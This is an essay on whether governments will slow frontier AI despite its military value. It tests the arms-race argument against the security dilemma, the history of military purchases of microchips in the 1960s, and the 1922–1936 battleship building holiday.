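# Can governments slow frontier technology when they want it for war?

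## The argument that governments will not slow military technology

Governments paid for much of the most advanced technology of the past century, often because they wanted it for war. The United States government funded the first atomic bombs and ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew. Armed forces now have the same interest in artificial intelligence (AI), while some researchers, officials and company heads want governments to slow it down because they think it is dangerous. A common answer is that no government will, because AI is too useful in war and a country that held back would only fall behind its rivals. This answer relies on a more general claim that governments do not slow technology they want for war. That claim is older than AI and can be tested against cases from a century of arms control.

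Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. States fund the most advanced technology that has military value.
2. States use whatever gives them an advantage, and a state that abstains either loses to its rivals or ends up imitating them.
3. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training that produces them, has such value.
4. No state can be sure that its rivals will hold back.

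Therefore governments will not slow AI.

Doubt about a rival's restraint gives a state a reason to keep developing a military technology, but the state could still accept the risk of slowing down if falling behind would do it little harm or if continuing looked worse. The conclusion that governments will not slow down therefore depends on the assumption that this doubt outweighs all the reasons to slow down. People who make the argument seldom state that assumption, though most of the disagreement is about it.

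### Who holds it

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reported discussing with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of very advanced AI because of its risks. Their consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first, and the risks of a Chinese system "would be far greater". *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes the exchange alongside two scholars who reached similar conclusions for different reasons. The legal scholar John McGinnis wrote in 2010 that verifying a ban on AI weapons was "beyond the capability of international institutions". Ted Greenwood, who studied nuclear arms control, wrote that as of 1986 no agreement had held back a technology that the United States both wanted at the time and was capable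 of pursuing. He thought agreements might have restrained the Soviet Union in only one area, the SALT II treaty's limit on the number of separately aimed warheads on existing missiles.

More recently, politicians and companies have used this argument to oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites US Vice President J.D. Vance, who described a "struggle between democratic and authoritarian models" and warned European allies against rules that might slow Western AI. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri, a law professor, sums up the resulting policy as "win first, tidy up later".

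The West Point cadets were making a prediction, whereas Vance and OpenAI were giving advice. Someone can accept the prediction and still regret it. Tomasik, for example, expected governments to end up controlling AI development, or at least working closely with the companies, and he wanted governments to cooperate. Abiri argues against the advice, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards for speed gains a lead that soon vanishes. But with a rival that close behind, a leader that stopped alone could lose its place within months.

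### Why a state doubts its rivals

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. The steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Later writers build on the account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). No authority above states can enforce their promises, so a policy that would benefit every state if all followed it may ruin a state that follows it alone.

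Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. But a fleet that large could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a strong navy before the First World War, Britain saw it as a threat. The Germans knew that in any quarrel Britain could attack their colonies and trade. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's article, emphasizes that states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war.

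Doubts about a rival's intentions are harder to remove because no government can bind its successors. Jervis argues in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that even certainty about a rival's present goodwill would not be enough, because the rival may turn aggressive later and no state can credibly guarantee that it will stay peaceful itself. A treaty on AI would face the same problem, since the next government might not keep a promise not to train a certain kind of model.

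Suspicion also reinforces itself. In Jervis's account, when an actor voices doubts about the others, they expect it to defect and become more likely to defect themselves, which makes its own defection more rational. So when a government declares that nobody will slow AI, it gives its rivals a reason to keep going.

### How competition selects technologies

The claim that states which abstain from a military technology lose to their rivals or imitate them has a separate basis. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, argued in 1979 that competing states come to resemble one another because each copies the military innovations of the most capable among them. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, find support for the related claim that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed the adoption of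 new technology, since countries want to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion. However, they study adoption, and they note that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. Their findings are therefore weaker evidence about the few countries that invent technology, which are the ones that matter for frontier AI.

In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind, published a theory of technological change based on this idea. He was answering historians who held that technology only opens a door and forces nobody through it. In February 2025 he restated his reply on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

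At first, any group can ignore a new technology. Then one group adopts it and grows richer or stronger, and the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to those who have it. Over long periods, the ways of living that survive are the ones that win such contests, even where many people would have preferred something else. This can happen without constant war, because governments imagine the war they might lose and change course beforehand. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers testing wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one aeroplane after another.

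Dafoe's main case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. The policy lasted about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Some fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan did make a choice, but could keep to it only until the West forced a different one.

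The same history also shows a very long delay. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, suggested that Japan could fall far behind before suffering for it because it is an island and hard to invade. On the open steppe it would not have had that freedom. The theory therefore cannot be used to predict much about timing without knowing how exposed the abstaining state is and how soon its rivals can exploit the gap. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, but he adds that the fear of losing ground to an adversary still shapes domestic politics almost everywhere.

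### What kind of military value AI has

Few people dispute that AI is useful to armed forces, but it is harder to say what kind of use it has. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI more to the combustion engine or electricity, which enable many other things, than to any specific weapon. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, also compare AI to electricity and examine it as a general-purpose technology.

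The comparison strengthens the argument in one respect. AI has both civilian and military uses, so a government that slowed it would give up economic growth as well as arms. According to the introduction to a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, policymakers must encourage enough innovation to keep an advantage over China and power the economy, while also guarding against a national security catastrophe and reassuring an anxious public.

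Comparing AI to engines or electric power also weakens the argument. An army takes years to reorganise itself around such technologies, and gains little from them until it does. If AI is similar, a lead of a few months in the underlying models may be worth much less than the same lead with a new bomb. Frontier AI is also only one part of AI. The 2018 article dealt chiefly with advanced but narrow applications, and a program that steers a drone onto its target may not need anything close to the largest models. Military demand for such a program therefore does not show that a state must have the most capable general-purpose model before anyone else.

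### Claims that people run together

The claim that governments will not slow AI is about their motives, which can change with an election or an accident. It is easy to confuse with the claim that governments cannot slow AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture belongs with the second claim. As Sandberg explains in *Differential Technology Development*, the conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If that is true, no government can prevent a technology for ever. But the conjecture sets no date, so a delay of fifty years would not contradict it. Sandberg takes the conjecture seriously and recommends changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangerous ones they protect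 against.

"Slowing" needs the same care, since people use it for several different policies.

| Term | Meaning | What it might look like for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Making a technology advance later or less quickly than it otherwise would, without stopping it | A government requires months of safety testing before each larger training run |
| Pause | A halt to a stated activity for a limited time or until a stated condition holds | Companies stop training models above a set size for one year |
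| Ban | A prohibition with no planned end | A law forbids anyone to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field |
| Limit on use | A rule on how people may employ a technology, which leaves its development free | An army may not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon |

A pause need not slow anything by much. Laboratories could spend the year on preparation and make up the lost time afterwards.

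Restraint by one state also differs from restraint by agreement. Greenwood wrote about agreements, and McGinnis's doubts about verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, apply only to agreements. Tokugawa Japan held back on firearms without a treaty. A state that holds back alone does not need promises from others, but it must be able to cope with what its rivals do next.

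Governments can agree to limit how a weapon is used without agreeing to slow the technology behind it, as they did in the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The United Nations issued the protocol in October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. It forbids the states that join it to use weapons meant to blind people. The Red Cross praised it as "an historic step for humanity" because governments had acted before the weapon reached the battlefield, and Sandberg reports broad support for the rule and little apparent interest in such weapons since. This is fair evidence that governments will sometimes accept a limit on use in advance, but it is not evidence that they will slow a technology. The protocol did not restrict laser research, and developers went on to make other weapons that dazzle people or blind equipment, which Sandberg thinks may partly circumvent the rule. Arms-control writers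 call this pattern substitution, the shift of effort from a limited technology to one that the limit does not cover.

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an imperfect ban caused no delay. Sandberg reviews many past attempts and finds that no ban was completely effective. That is bad news for anyone who hopes to keep a weapon out of the world permanently, but it doesn't settle whether the same bans delayed weapons by ten years.

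### Constraint and choice

The main objection in principle is that competition constrains states but still leaves them choices. Historians and sociologists who study inventions closely often make this point, because they find that decisions were made by people with ideas and interests who could have decided otherwise. Dafoe's reply also limits his own theory. He observes that scholars who work close up tend to find choice, while those who survey centuries tend to find patterns that no one chose, and both may be right at their own scale. The close view matters a good deal for AI policy, because a delay too short to notice in the history of civilisation could still be long enough to work out how to make a dangerous system safe.

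Jervis strengthens the objection. After describing the security dilemma, he asks "why are we not all dead?" A large part of his answer is that states are hard to destroy. A state that can survive being cheated does not have to cheat first out of fear. It can wait to see what the other side does and still respond in time. After the Napoleonic Wars, neither Britain nor Austria had a ruler above it, but they differed in how safely they could wait. Britain, protected by the sea and politically stable, took a relaxed view of minor wars and revolutions on the Continent. Austria could not, because it had strong neighbours on every side and would already be in grave danger by the time an aggressor revealed its intentions.

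Defenders of the argument reply that this room disappears when the stakes are high enough. Their best illustration comes from Jervis, who describes the American dispute over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Many people talk about AI the way the advocates talked about the bomb. Tomasik wrote that "whoever builds the first AI can take over the world". If that is so, the state that comes second may lose its sovereignty, even if a sea separates it from its rival. Jervis names the loss of sovereignty as the ultimate cost of being exploited.

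The reply is logically sound, but whether it describes AI depends on what leaders believe about the stakes. Jervis stresses that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual vulnerability. They can also overlook an option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would have spent a good deal of money to end up where they began. The author favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side might build.

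High stakes can also push governments towards restraint. Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely as the harm from mutual failure grows. For AI, the hard question is where leaders think the danger lies. In the reasoning Chalmers heard at West Point, it lies mostly in whose system comes first. Abiri, looking further ahead, expects a race to end in systems that nobody controls, in which case it hardly matters who wins. A government that holds the first view has a strong reason to hurry. One that shares Abiri's fear has a reason to want everyone to stop, though if it stopped alone, the others could keep racing. Much of the dispute over slowing AI depends on which of these beliefs governments hold, and theory cannot settle that.

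### Four questions for any case of restraint

History can help, provided that one asks the same things of each case.

1. What did the state want? Greenwood's claim is hard to refute as he phrased it, because one can always say of a country that accepted a limit that it never really wanted the weapon. The evidence has to come from before the limit, in budgets, orders and test programmes. Where a state gave up something it had no use for, its restraint is a poor guide to AI.

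2. What exactly did the limit cover? It might apply to research, testing, production, deployment or only use. Greenwood later allowed that the treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range nuclear missiles was arguably more significant than earlier agreements, and still held that it stopped one application of a known technology and not the technology's development. The narrower the limit, the more room it leaves for substitution.

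3. Could rivals check compliance? In a later article, on how great powers come to cooperate after large wars, Jervis argues that cooperation is easier when each state can see what the others are doing and get "timely warning" of a change. The important word is "timely". The fear is of breakout, which means leaving or cheating on an agreement quickly enough to gain an advantage before others can react. Inspectors who find a violation a year too late do not remove it.

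4. How much delay followed, compared with what would otherwise have happened? This is the hardest of the four to answer, since technologies also stall for reasons of their own. Dafoe notes that key ideas behind today's neural networks, the kind of software on which frontier AI runs, had little impact for years until computing became cheap enough, and no government was holding them back. A convention of 1977 prohibits the hostile use of weather modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and to this day no army has a weather weapon worth the name. But the American attempts at cloud seeding during the Vietnam War had already shown the technique to be limited and unreliable, so the treaty may have delayed very little.

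## Who pays for new technology: microchips in the 1960s and AI in the 2020s

The microchip is an especially strong example of the premise that states fund the most advanced technology with military value. In the early 1960s the United States government bought almost every microchip, or integrated circuit, that American companies made. A microchip puts a whole electronic circuit on one small piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon. Today's AI models run on its descendants. If governments set the pace of a technology by paying for it, the early history of the chip should show how.

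### The first customers

The armed forces wanted better electronics because their equipment kept failing. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) cites a 1952 study that found 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of trouble with vacuum tubes, the fragile glass devices that switched and amplified signals. The transistor, a small solid device that did the same job, was much tougher. But engineers still had to connect transistors by hand, and one bad connection in a large system could make the whole system fail.

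In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit, made entirely of semiconductor parts. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor applied for a patent on a version that could be mass-produced by building up the parts and their connections in layers on a flat surface. Private buyers were sceptical. IBM, which in 1960 was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* dates IBM's first computer with integrated circuits to 1969, although the start-up Scientific Data Systems had shipped a computer containing them in 1964.

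Two government decisions created the market for microchips. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype Apollo guidance computer would use integrated circuits. Shortly afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II, an intercontinental nuclear missile. Both agencies took a considerable risk on a technology that had barely been used outside the laboratory. The Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers* puts the Apollo computer's consumption at 200,000 chips, at $20 to $30 each. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user.

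The economist John Tilton later compiled the government's share of the market, and Slomovic reprints his figures. The last column here is the difference between the two before it.

| Year | Government share | Total US shipments ($ million) | Bought by the federal government ($ million) | Bought by everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 16 | 15 | 1 |
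| 1964 | 85% | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 79 | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 148 | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 228 | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 312 | 115 | 197 |

The government's share of the microchip market fell by more than half between 1964 and 1968, even though it never cut its purchases. They more than tripled, but everyone else's grew about thirty-three times. The exact timing of the decline is uncertain. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery 2011) reproduces Tilton's series but also includes another, which puts the government's share at 55% in 1965 and 10% by 1978. In both series, the government bought nearly all microchips for only two or three years.

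These figures also overstate military demand because they count NASA and the civil aviation authority along with the armed forces. The Moon flights were not a military program, even though rivalry with the Soviet Union did much to motivate them.

### How guaranteed orders lowered the price

As chipmakers produce more chips, they learn why some on each wafer fail, and the share that works goes up. Mowery cites Tilton's estimate that each doubling of the total number of early semiconductor devices ever produced cut the cost of making one by 20 to 30%. If each doubling cuts a starting cost *c* by a fraction *r*, the cost after *n* doublings is *c*(1 − *r*)ⁿ. After ten doublings, when the total is about a thousand times larger, a chip costs between 3 and 11% of what it did at the start.

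Prices fell on roughly that scale. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) charted the average price of an integrated circuit falling from $20 in 1963 to a projected $1 in 1970. If price followed cost, a fall of that size would take eight to thirteen doublings.

The government paid for the first doublings, though, when each chip cost the most and few civilian products could justify the price. In FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), the historian Leslie Berlin says the Department of Defense "was willing to pay almost anything for a lightweight, reliable circuit" because rockets and missiles depended on it. Slomovic reports that the military had already paid about twice as much per transistor, on average, as private buyers in the middle and late 1950s.

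How the government bought chips also mattered. It paid suppliers as work progressed, which gave young companies cash before they had finished products to sell, and it told them in detail what had failed. It also required a "second source", another American company able to make an identical part, so that one supplier's troubles would not delay a missile. This meant companies had to share designs and some production methods with competitors. Mowery argues that the policy spread know-how through the industry and helped new companies enter it. By the time civilian buyers wanted chips in quantity, several firms could make them cheaply.

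Britain offers a rough comparison. G. W. A. Dummer, an engineer at its Royal Radar Establishment, described the idea of the integrated circuit in 1952, six years before Kilby built one. But Britain supported electronics research on a much smaller scale than the United States, and in the late 1950s it was retreating from missile and space programmes while the Americans were expanding theirs. Mowery quotes another scholar's judgement that British policy was also less flexible and too remote from commercial use. These causes are hard to separate, but the comparison suggests that the chip would have arrived more slowly without the American orders.

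### Ruttan's wider claim

The economist Vernon Ruttan thought the chip was typical. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), he argued that military and defence-related research and purchasing played a major part in six general-purpose technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space systems. He came to this view late and unwillingly. He wrote that the military's role had been "sitting there in plain sight", but he had not noticed it when he discussed several of the same technologies in an earlier book.

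His best examples work like the Minuteman orders. In the late 1940s Boeing's engineers were considering a jet airliner but doubted that early sales would cover its development cost. Winning an Air Force contract for a jet tanker solved the problem, and the airliner became the Boeing 707. The first American nuclear power station for a commercial utility grew out of the Navy's 1950 decision to develop a submarine reactor. Ruttan maintains that only ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was ready to supply the money and expertise the internet needed.

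Ruttan's claim is mostly about speed. He says jet airliners would have come without military money, but much more slowly. If he is right, a government could have slowed such a technology early on by stopping its purchases.

*Review article*, an assessment of Ruttan's book in a journal on the economics of peace and security, finds his research "too casual to support the conclusions drawn". Some details of his account do look doubtful. He puts defence purchases at almost 80% of semiconductor sales in 1960, whereas the Commerce Department figures that Slomovic reprints show 48% for the whole federal government. He also says that the IBM 360 used integrated circuits, which Slomovic denies. His case survives both errors, since 48% is still a very large share for one customer, but both suggest more military influence, or earlier use of military technology, than the better figures support.

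A more serious difficulty is that the government seldom invented the technology itself. The transistor came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, which wanted something better than mechanical relays for its exchanges. Langlois (2019), in *Computers and Semiconductors*, says that private companies made all the major breakthroughs in transistors, with the military as one of their intended markets. He adds that scholars almost unanimously consider the government's research support much less important than its purchases.

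In the 1950s, the Army, Navy and Air Force each backed a different way of making circuits smaller. The Army put $26 million into a scheme for stacking tiny modules, most of it at the electronics company RCA. The Navy pursued circuits made of thin films, and the Air Force had a programme in "molecular electronics". Kilby's circuit didn't fit any of these programmes. He built it with Texas Instruments' own money, although the company apparently had only the military in mind as a customer. Mowery compares the prospect of a large contract to a prize. The government said what it would pay for, and it didn't have to predict correctly how it would be made.

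"Fund" in the first premise therefore covers both paying for invention and buying early products. The American government had a mixed record as an inventor of semiconductors. It was extremely effective as an early customer, but only until civilians began buying them too.

### When the military became a small customer

Across all semiconductors, including plain transistors, the federal share peaked at 48% in 1960 and fell to 6% by 1973. Companies then had less reason to meet the armed forces' requirements, which included chips that tolerated heat and radiation, elaborate proof of reliability, and a supply of the same part for as long as a weapon stayed in service. They could make more money selling the next civilian chip, and military chips began to lag behind commercial ones.

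In 1980 the Pentagon tried to regain its influence over the chip industry by launching the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme. It was planned to last six years and cost a little over $200 million, but it ran for ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Slomovic, writing while it was still under way, reported that its first phase had met its technical goals but that the armed forces had little success in getting the chips into weapons. Mowery later concluded that the programme failed to meet its objectives, which he took to show how little influence the government had once commercial products dominated the market. Intel refused to take part from the beginning, something no chipmaker could easily have done twenty years earlier. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices both gave the danger of severe security restrictions as one of their reasons.

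Yet the US government remained interested in chips as its share of purchases shrank. By 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, was arguing that national defence depended on a healthy civilian chip industry, then under pressure from Japan. The government agreed to pay half of the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers. So a state can be a minor buyer of a technology and still want its own companies to stay ahead in it, partly for military reasons.

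### The same measurement for AI

Public money also helped start AI. ARPA supported AI research from the early 1960s, and Ruttan admits that in the mid-1970s he would have seen little commercial importance in that work. Today the balance between public and private money in AI is closer to that of chips in the 1980s than in the Minuteman years.

In 2025 the Pentagon signed frontier AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its fiscal 2026 budget request included about $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. The four contracts at their full value would equal about 0.1% of that sum, and the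 whole autonomy request would equal less than 2%.

The two sides of this comparison measure different things. Tilton measured the government's share of sales, while the $725 billion is what four companies meant to invest, much of it in data centres that also serve customers with no interest in AI. The public budget request leaves out secret programmes, and Congress may not grant everything requested. Some military AI is also funded through larger budgets for aircraft or intelligence. Accounting for these differences could change the ratio several times over, but the Pentagon would still not be the main source of money for frontier AI. Armed forces can, however, shape what drone companies build, because they buy a great many drones.

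China is harder to judge. The state plays a larger direct part there, through investment funds, local governments and state-owned banks. The third phase of the national semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024 with the finance ministry and large state banks among its shareholders, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. But that money is meant for chips of all kinds over several years, and adding central funds to local ones can count the same yuan twice. The military share is even less certain, because China does not publish a budget for it that outsiders could compare with the Pentagon's. Beijing probably has more say than Washington over where AI investment goes, but any precise ratio of public to private money would be a guess.

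Ruttan foresaw part of this. He expected defence to contribute less to new technology in future, and argued in his book that military purchasing was unlikely to produce revolutionary technologies again without a major war. He also thought private companies could not be relied on to fill the gap, because they lacked the patience for work that might take twenty years to pay off. He seems to have been wrong about companies in the case of frontier AI, at least at the stage of building very large systems. His defenders could fairly reply that companies invested their billions after decades of publicly funded research had reduced the risk.

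### What a minor customer can still do

A government could slow frontier AI by spending less if it supplied most of the money, but the United States government does not. If the Pentagon cancelled all four contracts, the companies would lose some income and perhaps some prestige, but their plans depend on other customers and investors. A cut in state support might slow AI more in China, though for the reasons above it is hard to say how much.

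The government also had powers over the chip besides spending. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T under competition law. The 1956 settlement kept the company out of most business beyond telephones and led it to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates. The government thus used the law to spread a technology that a private laboratory had invented. It could also have used secrecy to restrict the technology. AT&T's Bell Labs was so afraid that the military would classify the transistor and confine it to weapons that it gave the armed forces only about a week's notice before announcing it. The military did not insist on secrecy.

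Slomovic adds that Bell Labs could keep the device to itself for so long only because it had done the research without government money. A state that pays for research usually learns about results early and can write restrictions into the contract, as the Pentagon did with its high-speed chip programme. When private investors pay, the government may find out late. Governments trying to slow frontier AI would therefore need reporting rules or inspections to get the information that came almost automatically with research contracts.

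Governments have other powers that do not depend on being a large customer. Washington can require a licence for exports, as it already does for advanced AI chips. It can attach conditions to what it buys, although a company can decline them, as Intel did. Governments also decide on permits for power stations and on the rules for connecting data centres and other large users to the grid. Any of these could delay the training of a large model more than a smaller defence budget would.

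A government that restricts a technology used across the economy faces more political opposition than one that cancels a missile, which disappoints only a few contractors. The companies selling the technology have money to lobby, and their customers like the product. American chipmakers once wanted only orders from Washington, but they began lobbying when Japanese competition threatened them in the 1980s. In 1986 they obtained a trade agreement on memory chips, even though it left American computer makers short of parts.

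The figures change the argument more than they weaken it. The claim that states fund the most advanced technology is a poor description of frontier AI in the United States, but a defender can argue instead that states want their own companies to lead, and SEMATECH is decent evidence for that. If private demand drives development, however, an agreement among armed forces to buy less AI would slow frontier AI very little, and a government would have to regulate a civilian industry instead.

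Governments have slowed a technology with military origins before, though not always on purpose. Nuclear power grew out of the bomb and submarine programmes, and in the mid-1970s the American industry seemed ready to expand quickly. By the end of the decade, Ruttan writes, worries about safety, health and the environment had unexpectedly halted the expansion. Cost and engineering problems also contributed, so regulation was not the only cause. The Navy was still able to keep its nuclear submarines because a submarine's reactor and a city's power station are separate machines, and a country can stop building one while it goes on building the other. Frontier AI is harder to divide this way because the Pentagon buys its models from the same companies that sell them to everyone else.

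## The battleship building holiday of 1922 to 1936

Only navies bought battleships, so shipyards stopped building them when governments stopped ordering. By contrast, governments lost much of their control over the microchip once civilians began buying it. In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that halted nearly all new construction of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, which were faster and usually less armoured. Admirals of the time measured a navy's strength by its capital ships. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt to the end of 1936.

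### The race after 1918

The United States, Britain and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War, but soon afterwards they were competing to build battleships. A 1916 American programme called for ten battleships and six battlecruisers. By November 1921 the yards had finished one of the sixteen, and the government had spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen. Japan's parliament approved an "eight-eight" fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. Japan also planned four ships of about 47,000 tons, larger than any battleship then afloat, with 18-inch guns.

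Britain first tried restraint. In *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), the historian John Maurer describes how it cancelled three large warships at the end of the First World War, hoping the Americans would slow down in return, but they did not. Prime Minister David Lloyd George sought a naval agreement at the Paris peace conference in 1919 and again through a special ambassador later that year, and failed both times. In the winter of 1920–21 his government reluctantly decided to compete. Britain already owed American lenders a huge war debt, and Admiral John Jellicoe, its commander at the battle of Jutland, had recommended keeping sixteen capital ships in the Pacific alone, at a running cost of £14 million a year.

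All three governments therefore met the strictest available test of wanting these ships, since all had approved programmes and the United States and Japan also had hulls in the yards. The American commitment was the weakest. Thomas Buckley, another historian in Goldstein and Maurer's book, reports serious doubts within President Warren Harding's administration that Congress would pay to finish the ships.

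### Why they signed

Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by offering to scrap all fifteen unfinished American ships. "One program inevitably leads to another," he told the delegates, and the only way out was "to end it now". *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) contains the speech and the detailed proposal, which named many of the ships each country would give up. The proposal covered 30 ships for the United States, 23 for Britain and 17 for Japan, including old ships, unfinished ones and some that were only planned.

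The offer suited the Americans better than it seemed to. Buckley gives an estimate that completing all three building programmes would have left the American, British and Japanese fleets in the proportion 10 to 11 to 9 by 1928. The United States would have paid for its whole programme and still had only the second-largest fleet. Hughes proposed 10 to 10 to 6 instead, at far lower cost. In Buckley's view, the administration won concessions, including the end of Britain's alliance with Japan, by giving up ships that neither Congress nor the public wanted to finish.

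According to a U.S. Navy history, people in Britain, France and Italy were also rejecting high defence spending, so their governments expected to gain votes from an agreement. The admirals at the conference had not expected Hughes's plan, and it became popular too quickly for them to resist.

Japan had the hardest choice. Its naval planners thought they needed 70% of American strength to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific, and Hughes offered 60%. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, believed that Japan would lose an open race against a much larger industrial economy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he also recognised that a treaty would shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan. His chief naval aide, Katō Kanji, thought the same industrial gap meant that Japan needed to prepare as fully as possible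 before war came. The minister prevailed, and Japan accepted 60%. In return, Britain and the United States agreed not to add fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Guam.

The Americans were also reading Japan's telegrams. Herbert Yardley ran a secret code-breaking office in New York, later known as the Black Chamber. On 28 November 1921 Tokyo authorised its delegates to accept 60% if pressed, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* says his staff decoded the message on 2 December. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later. According to the U.S. Army, the office decoded nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. The National Security Agency's *The Black Chamber* (2021) rates them "of mixed importance", because some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed, but agrees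 that they helped to bring Japan down to its minimum. The decoded messages do more to explain the ratio than to explain why Japan signed a treaty at all, since Tokyo had decided that it could accept 60% before any American read the telegram. The gap between 60% and 70% was also only 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed.

### What the treaty limited

The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), caps each navy's total tonnage. The ratio in the third column takes the American figure as 5.

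| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could lay the keel of a new one for ten years from the day the conference opened. Japan insisted on keeping its new battleship *Mutsu*, which schoolchildren had helped to pay for, so in return the United States could finish two ships and Britain could build two. France and Italy, whose fleets were older, could begin some replacements from 1927.

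The scrapping rules made it difficult to return a ship to service. The owner had six months from the treaty's entry into force to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, along with either the side armour or the engines. It had eighteen months to sink the ship, break it up or turn it permanently into a target. The United States used the unfinished battleship *Washington* as a target and sank it in November 1924. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship they kept, but generally could not fit bigger guns.

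These limits applied to ships, and navies remained free to design and test guns, armour and engines. In the London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the five powers gave up their right to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. France and Italy could still build the ships they had been entitled to begin in 1927 and 1929.

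### Cruisers, submarines and carriers

Hughes had wanted to limit smaller warships in the same ratio. France resented its small share of battleships and would accept it only if the treaty set no total for the ships it called defensive, including cruisers and submarines. Buckley thinks Britain, which wanted more cruisers, would probably have blocked those totals if France had not. Britain asked the conference to abolish submarines, and France refused that as well.

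The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies soon treated the maximum size as the standard. Britain and Japan began large cruiser programmes at once. The United States built eight 10,000-ton cruisers by the end of the decade, and Congress authorised fifteen more after a conference at Geneva failed to agree on limits in 1927. The London treaty capped American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the Washington treaty had left uncapped eight years earlier.

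The shift to aircraft carriers mattered more in the end. The Washington treaty let each power convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, which together used almost half of its carrier allowance. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which Hughes had listed for scrapping. In December 1941 they were two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor.

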